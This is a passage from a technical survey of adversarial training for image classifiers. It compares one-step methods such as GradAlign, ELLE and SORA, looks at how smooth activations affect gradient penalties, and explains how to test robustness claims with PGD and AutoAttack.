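Two other results do not fit this explanation. N-FGSM, a variant by de Jorge and colleagues, draws noise from a cube twice as wide, takes a step of $\epsilon$ and skips the clipping. Its perturbations have a root mean square of about $1.5\epsilon$ if the noise is unrelated to the gradient's signs, yet it resists collapse better than the original random start. *SORA* raises this objection and credits the variety of step lengths instead. The second result comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who trained on ImageNet at 6/255. Training with a random start collapsed after three epochs and ended at 0.1% robust accuracy, while plain FGSM reached 20.6%. They did not repeat these runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

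The random start also works only up to a limited perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10 it raises the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy is 0%. On SVHN, training collapses even at 8/255. Early stopping recovers some robustness, but at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 it gives only 22.2%, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training. Shortening the FGSM step is also limited, because the network never trains on full-size perturbations.

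### GradAlign

GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in the same paper, leaves the FGSM step at full length and penalizes low gradient alignment:

$$\ell(x+\delta_{FGSM}) + \lambda\,\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x),\,\nabla_x \ell(x+\eta)\big)\Big].$$

At each update, the training program computes the FGSM example, draws one random point $x+\eta$ within the perturbation budget, and adds the penalty to the adversarial loss. Unlike LLR, the penalty needs no inner search, but double backpropagation makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM training, and about as slow as five-step PGD training.

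The penalty weight $\lambda$ has to grow with the budget. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 0.2 at 8/255 and 2.0 at 16/255, and interpolated between these on a logarithmic scale. They trained ResNet-18 networks for 30 epochs without early stopping and tested them on 1,000 images, using 50-step PGD with 10 restarts. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
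|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| PGD, 2 steps, with GradAlign | 81.2% | 47.8% | 61.4% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

GradAlign prevents the collapse at both budgets, but its robust accuracy is 2.5 points below that of ten-step training at 8/255 and 4.4 points below at 16/255. At the smaller budget, it is also slightly less accurate under attack than two-step PGD, which needs only three gradients per image. GradAlign is more useful at 16/255, where some two-step runs collapsed and the standard deviation of robust accuracy across the two-step runs was 14 points.

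The gap to multi-step training is wider on SVHN. At 8/255, GradAlign reached 42.1% and ten-step PGD reached 52.1%. At 12/255, the figures were 24.0% and 38.3%. A classifier that always predicts the most common digit would score 18.5%.

AutoAttack lowers GradAlign's CIFAR-10 scores further, to 44.5% at 8/255 and 20.6% at 16/255. It lowers the random-start method's score to 42.8% at 8/255. Both methods lose between 2 and 3 points at 8/255, which suggests that GradAlign's advantage does not come from gradient masking.

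On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at the usual budgets. It reached 42.1% robust accuracy at 2/255 and 30.6% at 4/255, while GradAlign reached 41.4% and 30.5% and took about three times as long. GradAlign's main benefit is preventing collapse, so it adds nothing where FGSM training is already stable.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried replacing the random point in GradAlign's penalty with the FGSM example, but found no substantial difference. Adding CURE's penalty to FGSM training prevented the collapse too, and gave 47.3% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 25.4% at 16/255. They suggest that GradAlign does better at 16/255 because its penalty ignores the gradient's length.

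Other groups have found GradAlign less reliable. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used it to train CIFAR-100 networks at 10/255 and got 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 at 26/255, only one of the seven values of $\lambda$ they tried avoided both collapse and a network that gives every image the same label. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen no collapse in 200 epochs at 8/255, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues did at the same perturbation size and number of epochs, using a different learning-rate schedule and the default $\lambda$.

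The penalty can be misleading when $\lambda$ is too large. A network with constant output is perfectly linear, so its penalty should be zero, but its gradients are close to zero, which makes the angle between them unstable. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' runs with $\lambda = 8$, the penalty rose towards 1 as the network became constant.

### ELLE

ELLE avoids double backpropagation by penalizing the chord error, $E(x)$:

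$$\ell(x+\delta_{FGSM}) + \lambda\,E(x) .$$

Each update samples the chord error once per image, which means passing three extra copies of every image through the network.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues timed 30 epochs of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. FGSM took 5.06 minutes, ELLE 6.29 and GradAlign 15.89. ELLE's overhead of 24% over FGSM is surprisingly low for a method that uses three extra points per image. Small images may have left part of their GPU idle, so the extra points added little time. *SORA* measured a larger overhead on a different GPU, where ELLE took twice as long and used three times as much memory as a method with the same number of passes as FGSM.

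The chord error of a nearly linear network is tiny, so $\lambda$ has to be large. Abad Rocamora and colleagues recommend values between 4,000 and 20,000. Training still collapsed at some budgets when $\lambda$ was 1,000 or less on CIFAR-10, or 10,000 or less on SVHN. Much larger values prevented the collapse but lowered robust accuracy at small budgets.

A fixed penalty constrains the network even when training is not at risk of collapse. During the first 15 epochs, ELLE kept the chord error ten times lower than FGSM training did, although FGSM training had not yet collapsed. The adaptive version, ELLE-A, therefore starts with $\lambda = 0$ and raises it to its maximum whenever the chord error exceeds the average of all earlier batches by two standard deviations. On other batches, it multiplies $\lambda$ by 0.99, which halves the penalty about every 69 batches.

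The following table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies under AutoAttack, averaged over three 30-epoch runs:

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 26/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 44.7% | 17.5% | 10.0% |
| ELLE | 42.8% | 18.3% | 11.7% |
| ELLE-A | 44.3% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| N-FGSM | 44.8% | 20.6% | 11.0% |
| N-FGSM with ELLE-A | 45.1% | 20.5% | 12.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 47.0% | 24.8% | 14.4% |

The adaptive version of ELLE adds 1.5 points at 8/255 and roughly matches GradAlign in less than half the time. But N-FGSM, which has no linearity penalty, is more robust than ELLE at every budget up to 18/255. At 26/255, every one-step method is close to the 10% accuracy of guessing.

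ELLE's advantage is stability, which matters most in long training runs. With a 200-epoch schedule, N-FGSM collapsed on CIFAR-10 at 18/255 and above and on SVHN at 8/255 and above, while ELLE did not collapse at any budget tested. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also trained for 1,000 epochs at 18/255, 22/255 and 26/255. N-FGSM repeatedly lost and regained its robustness within a few epochs, while ELLE's robustness declined slowly, as in ordinary robust overfitting. The adaptive version of ELLE ended long runs with lower robust accuracy than the fixed version because it had more robust overfitting.

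Adding the adaptive penalty to N-FGSM improved robust accuracy over N-FGSM alone. On SVHN at 12/255, the combination reached 26.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 21.2% for N-FGSM alone and 33.0% for ten-step PGD. On ImageNet at 8/255, where plain FGSM training collapsed, the combination reached 14.6% under PGD, compared with 13.3% for N-FGSM alone. However, clean accuracy fell by 5 points.

Another experiment removed the FGSM examples and trained on clean images with only the chord penalty. On SVHN at 12/255, this gave 5.1% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, compared with 32.2% for the full method. At least on this dataset, then, near-linearity along random directions does not replace adversarial examples. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that training also needs information about the adversarial direction, which CURE gets from the gradient.

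*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (SEAT) penalizes the error of the first-order approximation, whose maximum $\gamma$ measures, and also scales the FGSM step. It attributes the collapse to FGSM's fixed perturbation magnitude and argues that bounding the approximation error implicitly scales the perturbation. Sivashankar and Selvam added a penalty that makes the network's weight matrices closer to orthogonal, and studied its effect on local linearity.

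### SORA

SORA (Second-Order Adaptive) controls the length of the step instead of adding a penalty. It estimates how far an attack can go before the loss starts to fall. On a quadratic loss that curves downwards along the FGSM direction $s$, this happens where the slope after a step of $t$, $\sum_i|g_i| + t\,s^\top H s$, reaches zero. Finding that point seems to require the Hessian, but two gradients are enough. Let $g'$ be the gradient after a trial step of length $\alpha$. On a quadratic loss $g' = g + \alpha Hs$, so $s^\top g' = \sum_i|g_i| + \alpha\, s^\top H s$. Solving for $s^\top H s$ gives the best step:

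$$t^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-r}, \qquad r = \frac{s^\top g'}{\sum_i |g_i|} .$$

The ratio $r$ is the share of the original slope that remains after the trial step. If half remains, the slope will reach zero at twice the length of the trial step. If $r$ is 1 or more, the loss is not curving downwards, and SORA takes the longest step it allows.

SORA uses the same two gradients as PertAlign, so it needs no extra passes. Unlike PertAlign, $r$ also falls when the gradient shrinks without changing direction.

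On the two-variable loss $a + 0.2b - c\,ab$ with $c = 1$, the gradient is $(1, 0.2)$ at the image and $(0, -0.8)$ after a full step to $(1,1)$. The ratio of the final slope along the step to the initial slope is $-0.8/1.2$, or about −0.67. The formula therefore gives a best step of $1/1.67 = 0.6$, which is exactly where the loss peaks along this line. The gain there is 0.36, a fifth of the multi-step attack's 1.8. Controlling the step length fixes overshooting, but the attack still moves $b$ the wrong way. For $c$ between 0.2 and 0.6, where the wrong direction is the only problem, the formula does not shorten the step.

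In the example, with the perturbation held at a shorter step of $(0.6, 0.6)$, the loss falls by 0.36 for each unit increase in $c$, compared with 1 at FGSM's corner. Training on the shorter step would still make the surface more curved, but more slowly.

The algorithm in *SORA* departs from this derivation in several ways:

- It uses a running average of $r$ from earlier batches, with a weight of 0.05 on the newest, so all images in a batch share one maximum step.
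- It replaces $\alpha$ in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and caps the step at $2\epsilon$. At 8/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the step shortens only when the average ratio drops below about 0.68.
- It draws a separate step for each pixel value, uniformly between zero and the maximum.
- It starts from random noise and does not clip the perturbation to the budget. At 8/255, a training example can therefore change a pixel value by up to 24/255.

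On CIFAR-10, SORA's step size stayed at its cap for nearly all of training, so the curvature estimate had almost no effect. SORA was then effectively an FGSM variant with noise and no clipping, much like N-FGSM. The two methods gave nearly the same robustness under AutoAttack at 8/255, where a ResNet-18 reached 43.8% with SORA and 44.0% with N-FGSM, compared with 46.2% for ten-step PGD training. At 16/255, tested with ten-step PGD, SORA was 2.1 points less robust than N-FGSM but had 6.5 points more clean accuracy.

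The adaptive step matters more on the tissue images of PathMNIST, where the algorithm kept adjusting it. *SORA* compares the method there and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with N-FGSM and AAER. AAER, by Lin and colleagues, adds a penalty on abnormal adversarial examples. All networks are ResNet-18s with a budget of 8/255:

| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
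|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| AAER | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

On ImageNet-100, SORA's lead in robust accuracy is small, but its clean accuracy is 8 to 9 points higher than the two alternatives'. Its lead on PathMNIST is much larger, but part of it comes from tuning. The SORA team chose its constants on PathMNIST and ran the other methods with their recommended settings. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its PathMNIST accuracy under ten-step PGD from 18.8% to 37.1%, and the best of ten settings for AAER reached 32.6%, compared with SORA's average of 43.6%. On CIFAR-10, however, the shorter step lowered N-FGSM's robust accuracy from 48.7% to 39.8%.

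The argument for SORA's fixed set of constants is that it avoids such trade-offs, but SORA's accuracy on PathMNIST is sensitive to their values. Raising the numerator from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 19.9%. ELLE did nearly as well as SORA on this dataset, with 34.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the difference was within the variation between runs.

An ablation on PathMNIST supports the adaptive step. Removing it reduced accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, and clamping the step size reduced it to 34.1%. Removing the random step for each pixel value barely changed accuracy, which was 45.4%. This is weak support for the idea that variety in step length prevents the collapse.

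### Choosing a method

Plain FGSM is enough at small budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that all the methods they compared performed almost equally well up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a short schedule, N-FGSM is a sensible default because it needs no more gradient computations than FGSM, and the penalties barely improve on its results. For larger budgets or hundreds of epochs, adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM protects against a late collapse, provided the GPU has enough memory for the extra copies. GradAlign is harder to justify now that ELLE-A gives similar robustness in less time.

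Methods that are stable on CIFAR-10 can fail on an unfamiliar dataset. SORA is worth trying first on such data because it needs no more passes than FGSM and adjusts its step during training.

In *SORA*'s tests, two-step PGD training, the natural alternative to one-step training, was slightly less robust than SORA on CIFAR-10 (42.3% under AutoAttack) but more robust on PathMNIST (40.8%). Ten-step PGD training reached 50.7% on PathMNIST, 15 points more than the one-step SORA.

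Tuning can also cancel the computation saved by one-step training. Ten-step PGD training needs eleven gradients per image, so finding a good setting with six FGSM-style runs takes more computation than one run of ten-step PGD.

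## Smooth activations and gradient penalties

CURE, LLR and the one-step methods change the training loss or the perturbations used in training. A network's activation function also affects the curvature of its loss, and can determine whether a penalty works. A penalty on the size of the input gradient, one of the simplest, fails on an ImageNet network with ReLUs but comes close to adversarial training when the ReLUs are replaced with smooth activations.

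### How activations bend the loss

A ReLU does all its bending at the kink, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Softplus replaces the kink with a smooth curve:

$$s(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z}), \qquad s'(z) = \sigma(\beta z), \qquad s''(z) = \beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big).$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ as before, and $\beta$ sets the sharpness. The product $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is largest at $z = 0$, where it equals 1/4, so the maximum second derivative is $\beta/4$. Swish, another smooth activation, is defined as $z\,\sigma(\beta z)$, and its maximum second derivative is $\beta/2$. With $\beta = 1$ it is also called SiLU.

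Smoothing a ReLU spreads its change in slope over a range of inputs but does not remove it. If the slope rises by 1 over a range of width $w$, the second derivative must be at least $1/w$ somewhere in that range. The slope of softplus with sharpness $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over a width of $4.4/\beta$. This width is 4.4 at $\beta = 1$ but only 0.16 at $\beta = 28$, where the maximum second derivative is 7. If an attack moves a unit's input across zero by much more than this width, the slope changes almost as much as it would with a ReLU.

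Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, show how the activation enters the input Hessian. For a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = \sum_j a_j\,\psi(w_j^\top x)$, the Hessian of the output is

$$\sum_j a_j\,\psi''(w_j^\top x)\,w_j w_j^\top .$$

A network's curvature depends on its weights as much as on $\psi''$. Multiplying the incoming weights of a softplus with sharpness 1 by $\beta$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\beta$ has the same effect as using a softplus with sharpness $\beta$. An activation with small $\psi''$ therefore limits the network's curvature only if the weights are also limited. For this reason, Srinivas and colleagues limited both in their low-curvature networks.

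Lowering curvature through the activation does not guarantee robustness. In Srinivas and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, softplus with weight decay, which keeps weights small, cut the normalized curvature from 271 to 70. Robust accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 0.1 rose only from 37.6% to 38.0%, because the gradients stayed almost as large.

### Low-curvature activations and overfitting

Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD at 8/255, changing only the activation, and tested each network with twenty-step PGD and five restarts. Besides ReLU and SiLU, they used GELU and Mish, which are smooth functions similar to SiLU, and LiSHT, which is $z\tanh z$.

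| Activation | Second derivative at 0 | Robust accuracy, training images | Test images, last epoch | Test images, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% |
| ReLU | kink | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 65.5% | 49.3% | 50.2% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 57.0% | 49.2% | 49.6% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |

The accuracy gap between training and test images shrinks from 45 points with LiSHT to 7 with SiLU, almost entirely because accuracy on the training images is lower. ReLU has the most robust checkpoint. Low-curvature activations thus reduced robust overfitting but did not produce a more robust CIFAR-10 network than early stopping did.

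On CIFAR-100, SiLU was 5.5 points ahead of ReLU at the last epoch (24.3% against 18.8%), but their best checkpoints were nearly equal, at 25.8% and 25.9%. SiLU helped there by letting networks train to the end without losing much robustness.

An activation does not have to be smooth to have this effect. A leaky ReLU has a small slope for negative inputs instead of zero, so its kink is milder. When that slope was 0.5, the gap between training and test robustness was 4 points, compared with 33 for an ordinary ReLU. LiSHT, which is smooth, overfitted more than ReLU, perhaps because its slope changes by 2 in total instead of 1.

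Singla and colleagues also varied the sharpness of Swish. As its maximum second derivative rose from 0.25 to 5, robust accuracy at the last epoch rose from 47.0% to 89.2% on training images and from 45.2% to 50.6% on test images. Networks with sharper activations overfitted more but were still more robust on test images. This does not fit the paper's theoretical argument, which uses the bound from CURE to suggest that lower activation curvature should increase robustness if the gradient and the loss margin stay the same.

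### Robustness peaks at intermediate curvature

Yu and colleagues tested this relationship over a wider range in 2026. They used three related functions with maximum second derivatives of $\beta/4$ (softplus), $\beta/2$ (Swish) and $\beta$ (a more complicated function built from Swish). For each function, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at every integer sharpness from 1 to 50. They trained the networks with DAJAT, a form of adversarial training with data augmentation, and tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255.

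The three curves of robust accuracy differed when plotted against sharpness but nearly coincided when plotted against the maximum second derivative, up to a value of 15. On the second plot, all three peaked between 4 and 10. The same range was best with two other training methods, with a WideResNet-28-10, and on CIFAR-100.

| Activation | Maximum second derivative | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
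| ELU | 1.0 | 78.4% | 43.1% |
| Swish, sharpness 1 | 0.5 | 82.5% | 48.1% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.9% | 51.7% |
| ReLU | infinite | 85.2% | 51.4% |
| Softplus, sharpness 28 | 7 | 86.7% | 54.6% |
| Swish, sharpness 14 | 7 | 87.2% | 54.8% |

The best activations resemble a ReLU with a slightly rounded corner. They gain more than 3 points over ReLU, but Yu and colleagues ran each setting only once and compared tuned functions with untuned ones. The maximum second derivative does not fully explain robustness. ELU, which curves only for negative inputs, has a higher maximum than GELU but is 8.6 points less robust.

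Yu and colleagues attribute the low end of the range to a loss of capacity. As its sharpness approaches zero, Swish becomes linear, and a network with linear activations can only compute a linear function. Clean accuracy in ordinary training also fell once the maximum dropped below about 4. For the high end, they point to sharper curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, which researchers associate with worse performance on new data. They measured this curvature on normally trained networks and did not measure curvature with respect to the input.

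Their results therefore rule out making every activation as gentle as possible, but they don't refute the idea that a model is more robust when its loss has less input curvature. A classifier's function has to curve somewhere to separate the classes, and in a robust classifier those curved regions need to be far from the images. Sharp activations probably make this easier, because each unit is almost linear except in a narrow range.

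The best sharpness may also depend on the amount of training data. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, trained WideResNet-28-10 networks with ten-step PGD, both on CIFAR-10 alone and with six million synthetic images added. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Activation | CIFAR-10 only | With synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
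| Softplus, sharpness 1 | 44.4% | 49.1% |
| SiLU | 47.5% | 55.1% |
| ReLU | 46.0% | 59.3% |
| Softplus, trainable sharpness | 46.7% | 60.9% |

SiLU does better than ReLU on the small dataset and worse on the large one, as one would expect if low curvature mainly prevents overfitting. With the synthetic images, making the sharpness of softplus trainable added 11.8 points, although it added only one parameter to the network. Dai and colleagues found that training moved softplus towards the shape of a ReLU.

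### Penalizing the gradient at clean images

A gradient penalty is simpler than CURE or LLR because it uses only the unmodified image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer on ImageNet with the loss

$$0.8\,\ell(x) + 1.2\,\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|, \qquad \epsilon = 4/255 .$$

Up to a constant factor, this objective is the loss that the linear approximation gives after an FGSM attack at 6/255. If the loss were exactly linear, minimizing the objective would amount to adversarial training at that budget.

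They compared the network with one trained on three-step PGD at 4/255. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, 3 steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Training with the gradient penalty reaches 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255. The published version of the adversarially trained network scores 56.16%. The gap between the two methods grows from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255, as we would expect if curvature makes the penalty underestimate the effect of larger perturbations. A larger penalty weight narrowed the gap to 3.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

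Each update with the penalty took five passes through the network, compared with eight for three-step adversarial training and two for ordinary training. On eight V100 GPUs, a batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 2.94 with three-step training and 0.75 with ordinary training, so the penalty took 37% less time than three-step training. Two-step PGD would take six passes, but the study does not include it.

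It does include FGSM training with a random start, which takes four passes. That run collapsed after epoch 43, and by epoch 57 its accuracy was 52% under FGSM and 9.8% under 100-step PGD. Just before the collapse, the FGSM network was 0.8 points less robust than the gradient-penalty network. The gradient-penalty network did not collapse, perhaps because its training never rewards it for lowering the loss at a single attacked point.

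Penalizing the gradient at images perturbed by PGD, starting from the adversarially trained network, raised robust accuracy only from 56.1% to 56.5%. The gradient penalty and adversarial training seem to have largely the same effect.

### Why the penalty needs smooth activations

Earlier studies had found gradient penalties much weaker than adversarial training. To find out why, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pre-trained ResNet-50 and made copies with GELU and SiLU in place of its ReLUs. They fine-tuned all the versions for three epochs, then trained each for 50 epochs with both methods. Accuracies under AutoAttack are again at 4/255:

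| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised robust accuracy by 23.8 points with the gradient penalty and by 1.8 points with adversarial training. The ReLU network's low clean accuracy suggests that optimization failed at this penalty strength, rather than that gradients were masked, which would more likely have left clean accuracy high.

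Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to the ReLU's kinks, which leave the gradient penalty without a derivative at some points, so gradient descent may not reduce it. A single unit with output $a\,\psi(wx)$ shows what goes wrong. Its input gradient is $g = a\,w\,\psi'(wx)$, and lowering the penalty requires the derivative of $g$ with respect to the weight:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial w} = a\,\psi'(wx) + a\,w\,x\,\psi''(wx) .$$

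The optimizer uses the first term to shrink the slope of a unit that is already on. The second term describes how changing the weight switches the unit on or off. With a ReLU, the second term is zero except at the kink, so the optimizer cannot anticipate when a small weight change will make the gradient jump. Adversarial training does not need $\psi''$ because it lowers the loss itself, which does not jump at a kink.

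Even with smooth activations, training broke down without an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, or if the initial learning rate was too high. These settings may explain some of the earlier failures.

A gradient penalty can work even when the activation is close to ReLU. Srinivas and colleagues tested one that was effective with softplus at a sharpness of 1,000, which has a maximum second derivative of 250. However, their perturbations were much smaller, so the network did not need as strong a penalty.

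Smoothing the activations after training achieves much less. *Curvature Tuning* (2025) replaces the ReLUs of a trained network with smoother functions without retraining it. With Swish, robust accuracy under a per-pixel budget rose from 11.2% to 13.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 0% to 4.5% on ImageNet.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) avoids differentiating the input gradient. It builds a penalty from a linear approximation of the network, computed from the network's weights, which takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. The resulting networks match three-step adversarial training for perturbations of up to 2% of the input's Euclidean length, but do worse for larger ones. FGSM at 4/255 changes an image with a root mean square pixel value of 0.5 by about 3%, so 2% is small by the usual standards.

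### Making a fair comparison

When a curvature penalty and adversarial training are compared using different activations, the difference in robust accuracy can easily come from the activation rather than the method. CURE's robust accuracy was 4 to 7 points below that of adversarial training, and LLR's was 2 to 3 points above it on CIFAR-10. Changing only the activation changed the robust accuracy of adversarial training by more than 3 points in Yu and colleagues' experiments and by up to 12 in Dai and colleagues'. Comparisons should therefore use the same activation for both methods.

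Using the same activation for both methods is not enough if it suits only one of them. In the ResNet-50 results, the gradient penalty looks useless with ReLUs but is within 3 points of adversarial training with SiLU. It is better to try several activations with each method and compare each method's best network.

The schedule has to match as well, including the rule for choosing a checkpoint. In Singla and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, SiLU had either a large advantage over ReLU or none, depending on whether the checkpoint came from the last epoch or the best one. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues kept the number of epochs and the data augmentation the same for their two Swin Transformers, but halved the learning rate for the gradient penalty.

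The baseline also needs to be strong. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same group's gradient penalty reached 39.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.1% for a ResNet-18 trained with three-step adversarial training, and the gradient penalty had 8 points more clean accuracy. But that baseline was weak, since Abad Rocamora and colleagues got 47.0% from ten-step training in a tenth of the epochs, 7.4 points above the gradient penalty.

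## Testing a near-linear model against multi-step adversarial training

A model can have similar accuracy under FGSM and PGD because its loss is nearly linear, or because both attacks are failing. To find out which, the tester attacks the model with progressively stronger methods and measures how far its accuracy falls. The tester then runs the same attacks on a comparable model trained with multi-step adversarial training to see whether the first model is as robust.

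### Attacks to run, from cheap to expensive

The test that needs the least compute is FGSM at radii from 1/255 to well beyond the training budget. On a robust model, accuracy falls steadily as the radius grows. If it rises anywhere, the loss bends along the FGSM direction, and training has probably collapsed. A second test steps against the gradient's sign, which should make images easier to classify. *SORA* reports this test on a collapsed CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy stayed high at 2/255 in the reverse direction but dropped sharply at 6/255, which could not happen on a nearly linear surface. A steady fall in accuracy under FGSM rules out only this kind of failure, since the model may still be weak in other directions.

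The next test is PGD at the full budget with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps. If accuracy levels off close to the FGSM figure, more steps add little, as expected with a near-linear loss. If accuracy is still falling at 100 steps, the attack needs more steps. High accuracy under a short PGD attack is weak evidence of robustness, since the collapsed network that Pan tested still had 86% accuracy under three steps of 2/255. Three such steps from the unmodified image reach at most 6/255. A collapsed network may do best around that distance, since the one in *SORA* had its highest FGSM accuracy there.

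Accuracy can also level off because the attack's search has stalled. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations on four robust networks, using seven step sizes. Most runs stopped improving early, at a level that depended on the step size, so it is worth trying several. In a comparison on 43 models, a step size of a quarter of the perturbation budget worked best on average. Steps of twice the budget did best mainly on models whose gradients were unhelpful, probably because such large steps make the search partly random. If they beat smaller steps on a new model, its gradients may be unhelpful too.

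Another check is to raise the budget to 128/255. The attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a working attack should reduce accuracy to chance or below.

Restarts and different losses come next. If ten random starts find many more errors than one, the surface has separate peaks that a single run misses. Changing the loss matters because high confidence can flatten the cross-entropy, and a flat loss looks perfectly linear. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

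$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{k\neq y} z_k - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

The numerator is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, which is negative when the network classifies the input correctly. The denominator is the gap between the largest logit, $z_{(1)}$, and the third-largest, $z_{(3)}$. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes both by the same factor, so confidence alone cannot flatten this loss. One CIFAR-10 defence had 89.5% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.0% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss. For LLR the difference was only 2.9 points.

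The next test is AutoAttack, which runs about 1,900 gradient-based iterations on an image if the model keeps classifying it correctly. It usually lowers accuracy a few points below a thorough PGD test, and a much larger drop means that PGD was failing. Two of Pan's collapsed networks had about 25% accuracy under 50-step PGD, which suggests some robustness, but 7.5% under AutoAttack. One of them also kept 59.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD on the validation images used to select checkpoints, so the final test needs images that weren't used to choose the model.

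The last test is a gradient-free attack. AutoAttack includes one, Square Attack, but its separate score is also informative because it should find fewer errors than the gradient-based attacks on a model with useful gradients. LLR, for example, has 60.0% accuracy under Square Attack and 52.8% under the full AutoAttack set. Square Attack found more errors than the gradient-based attacks on k-winners-take-all, a defence that makes the network discontinuous by keeping only the largest activations in each layer. Accuracy was 32.3% under the best gradient-based attack and 20.4% under Square Attack. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack more queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%.

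Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness, so an unusual defence also needs an attack designed for it. For a network trained with a linearity penalty, one option is to start PGD from the perturbation where the linear approximation is least accurate, since the penalty has worked least well there.

### The published CURE and LLR models

Croce and Hein's 2020 tests of the original CURE and LLR models provide an independent comparison with multi-step training from the same period. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at a perturbation size of 8/255, except for TRADES, which was tested at the slightly smaller 0.031. In the architecture names, the first number is the depth and the second is the width.

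| Training | Architecture | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 33.7% |
| CURE | WideResNet-28-10 | 83.1% | 38.5% |
| LLR | WideResNet-40-8 | 86.3% | 52.8% |
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| PGD with early stopping | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| FGSM with a random start | PreActResNet-18 | 83.3% | 43.2% |

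The larger CURE network is 5.5 points less robust than Mądry and colleagues' network, and its clean accuracy is also lower. The smaller CURE network is 9.5 points less robust than Wong and colleagues' one-step network, which has a similar architecture. However, AutoAttack lowered CURE's published figures by less than 3 points, while several other CIFAR-10 defences in the same evaluation lost 23 to 40 points.

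LLR did much better. It scored 8.8 points higher than Mądry and colleagues' network, matched TRADES, and was 0.6 points behind PGD with early stopping. Rice, Wong and Kolter got the early-stopping result with a network that had roughly five times as many weights as LLR's, so the comparison does not show that PGD is the better method. LLR was competitive with the best multi-step training of its time on the original CIFAR-10 training set.

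Many models have since surpassed these results. In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, with LLR ranked 69th, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's one-step model 80th and CURE 87th. (The leaderboard lists the CURE network as a ResNet-18, but its clean accuracy matches that of the WideResNet.) Bunzel puts the average robust accuracy on this leaderboard at 53.4%, slightly above LLR's.

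### One-step methods in a controlled benchmark

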